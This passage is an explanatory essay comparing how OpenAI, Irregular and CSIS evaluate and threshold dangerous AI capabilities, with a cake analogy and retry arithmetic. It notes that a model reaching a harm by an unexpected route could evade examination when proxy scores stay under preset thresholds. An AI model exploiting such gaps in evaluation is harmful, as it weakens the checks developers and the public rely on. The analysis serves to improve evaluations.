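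OpenAI similarly intends its deep dives to validate its automated tests, which measure proxies for a capability and are quick enough for frequent releases. But when a model's automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI chose in advance, the advisory group may decide that no further action is necessary. A model that can complete the whole chain in an unexpected way could then escape closer examination, unless someone noticed it for another reason.

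Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* addresses alternative routes more directly. It proposes listing several sets of components for each threat and treating a model as posing the threat if it meets all the requirements in at least one set. For the birthday cake on the island, one set might be baking, packing and using the post. Another might be finding a bakery on the island and paying it online. Someone who can't bake could still meet the second set, so a test of baking alone would wrongly rule out a cake. Someone who can bake and pay online, but can't do anything else in either set, meets neither.

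To decide whether a model meets a requirement, Irregular tests it on tasks of increasing difficulty and finds the point at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, for example 10%. That level is a cautious choice for a single skill, but it doesn't translate easily into an end-to-end success rate. If a model succeeded at each of five components 10% of the time, it would complete all five in one attempt out of 100,000, assuming independence. If it could recognise its failures and try each step ten times, it would complete all five about 12% of the time. Whether a set of components describes a real danger therefore depends on retries, which the list of components leaves out. The list also omits any route the experts missed.

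CSIS proposes that evaluators report both the outcome and the bottleneck that the model weakens. They would state which harm they are assessing, who the actor is and what that actor already has. They would then measure how much weakening the bottleneck changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and list the human work and physical constraints that remain. Readers could see why a model counts as dangerous for a trained team but not for a novice. However, evaluators would need separate tests for each kind of actor, and trials with experts are difficult to run.

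CSIS wants safeguards to protect the specific barrier that AI is weakening. For hacking, that might mean controlling access to the most capable models. For biology, it includes having companies that make synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. An AI company can't put those checks in place by itself, so a threshold in its policy can trigger only some of the protections that a component test might justify.
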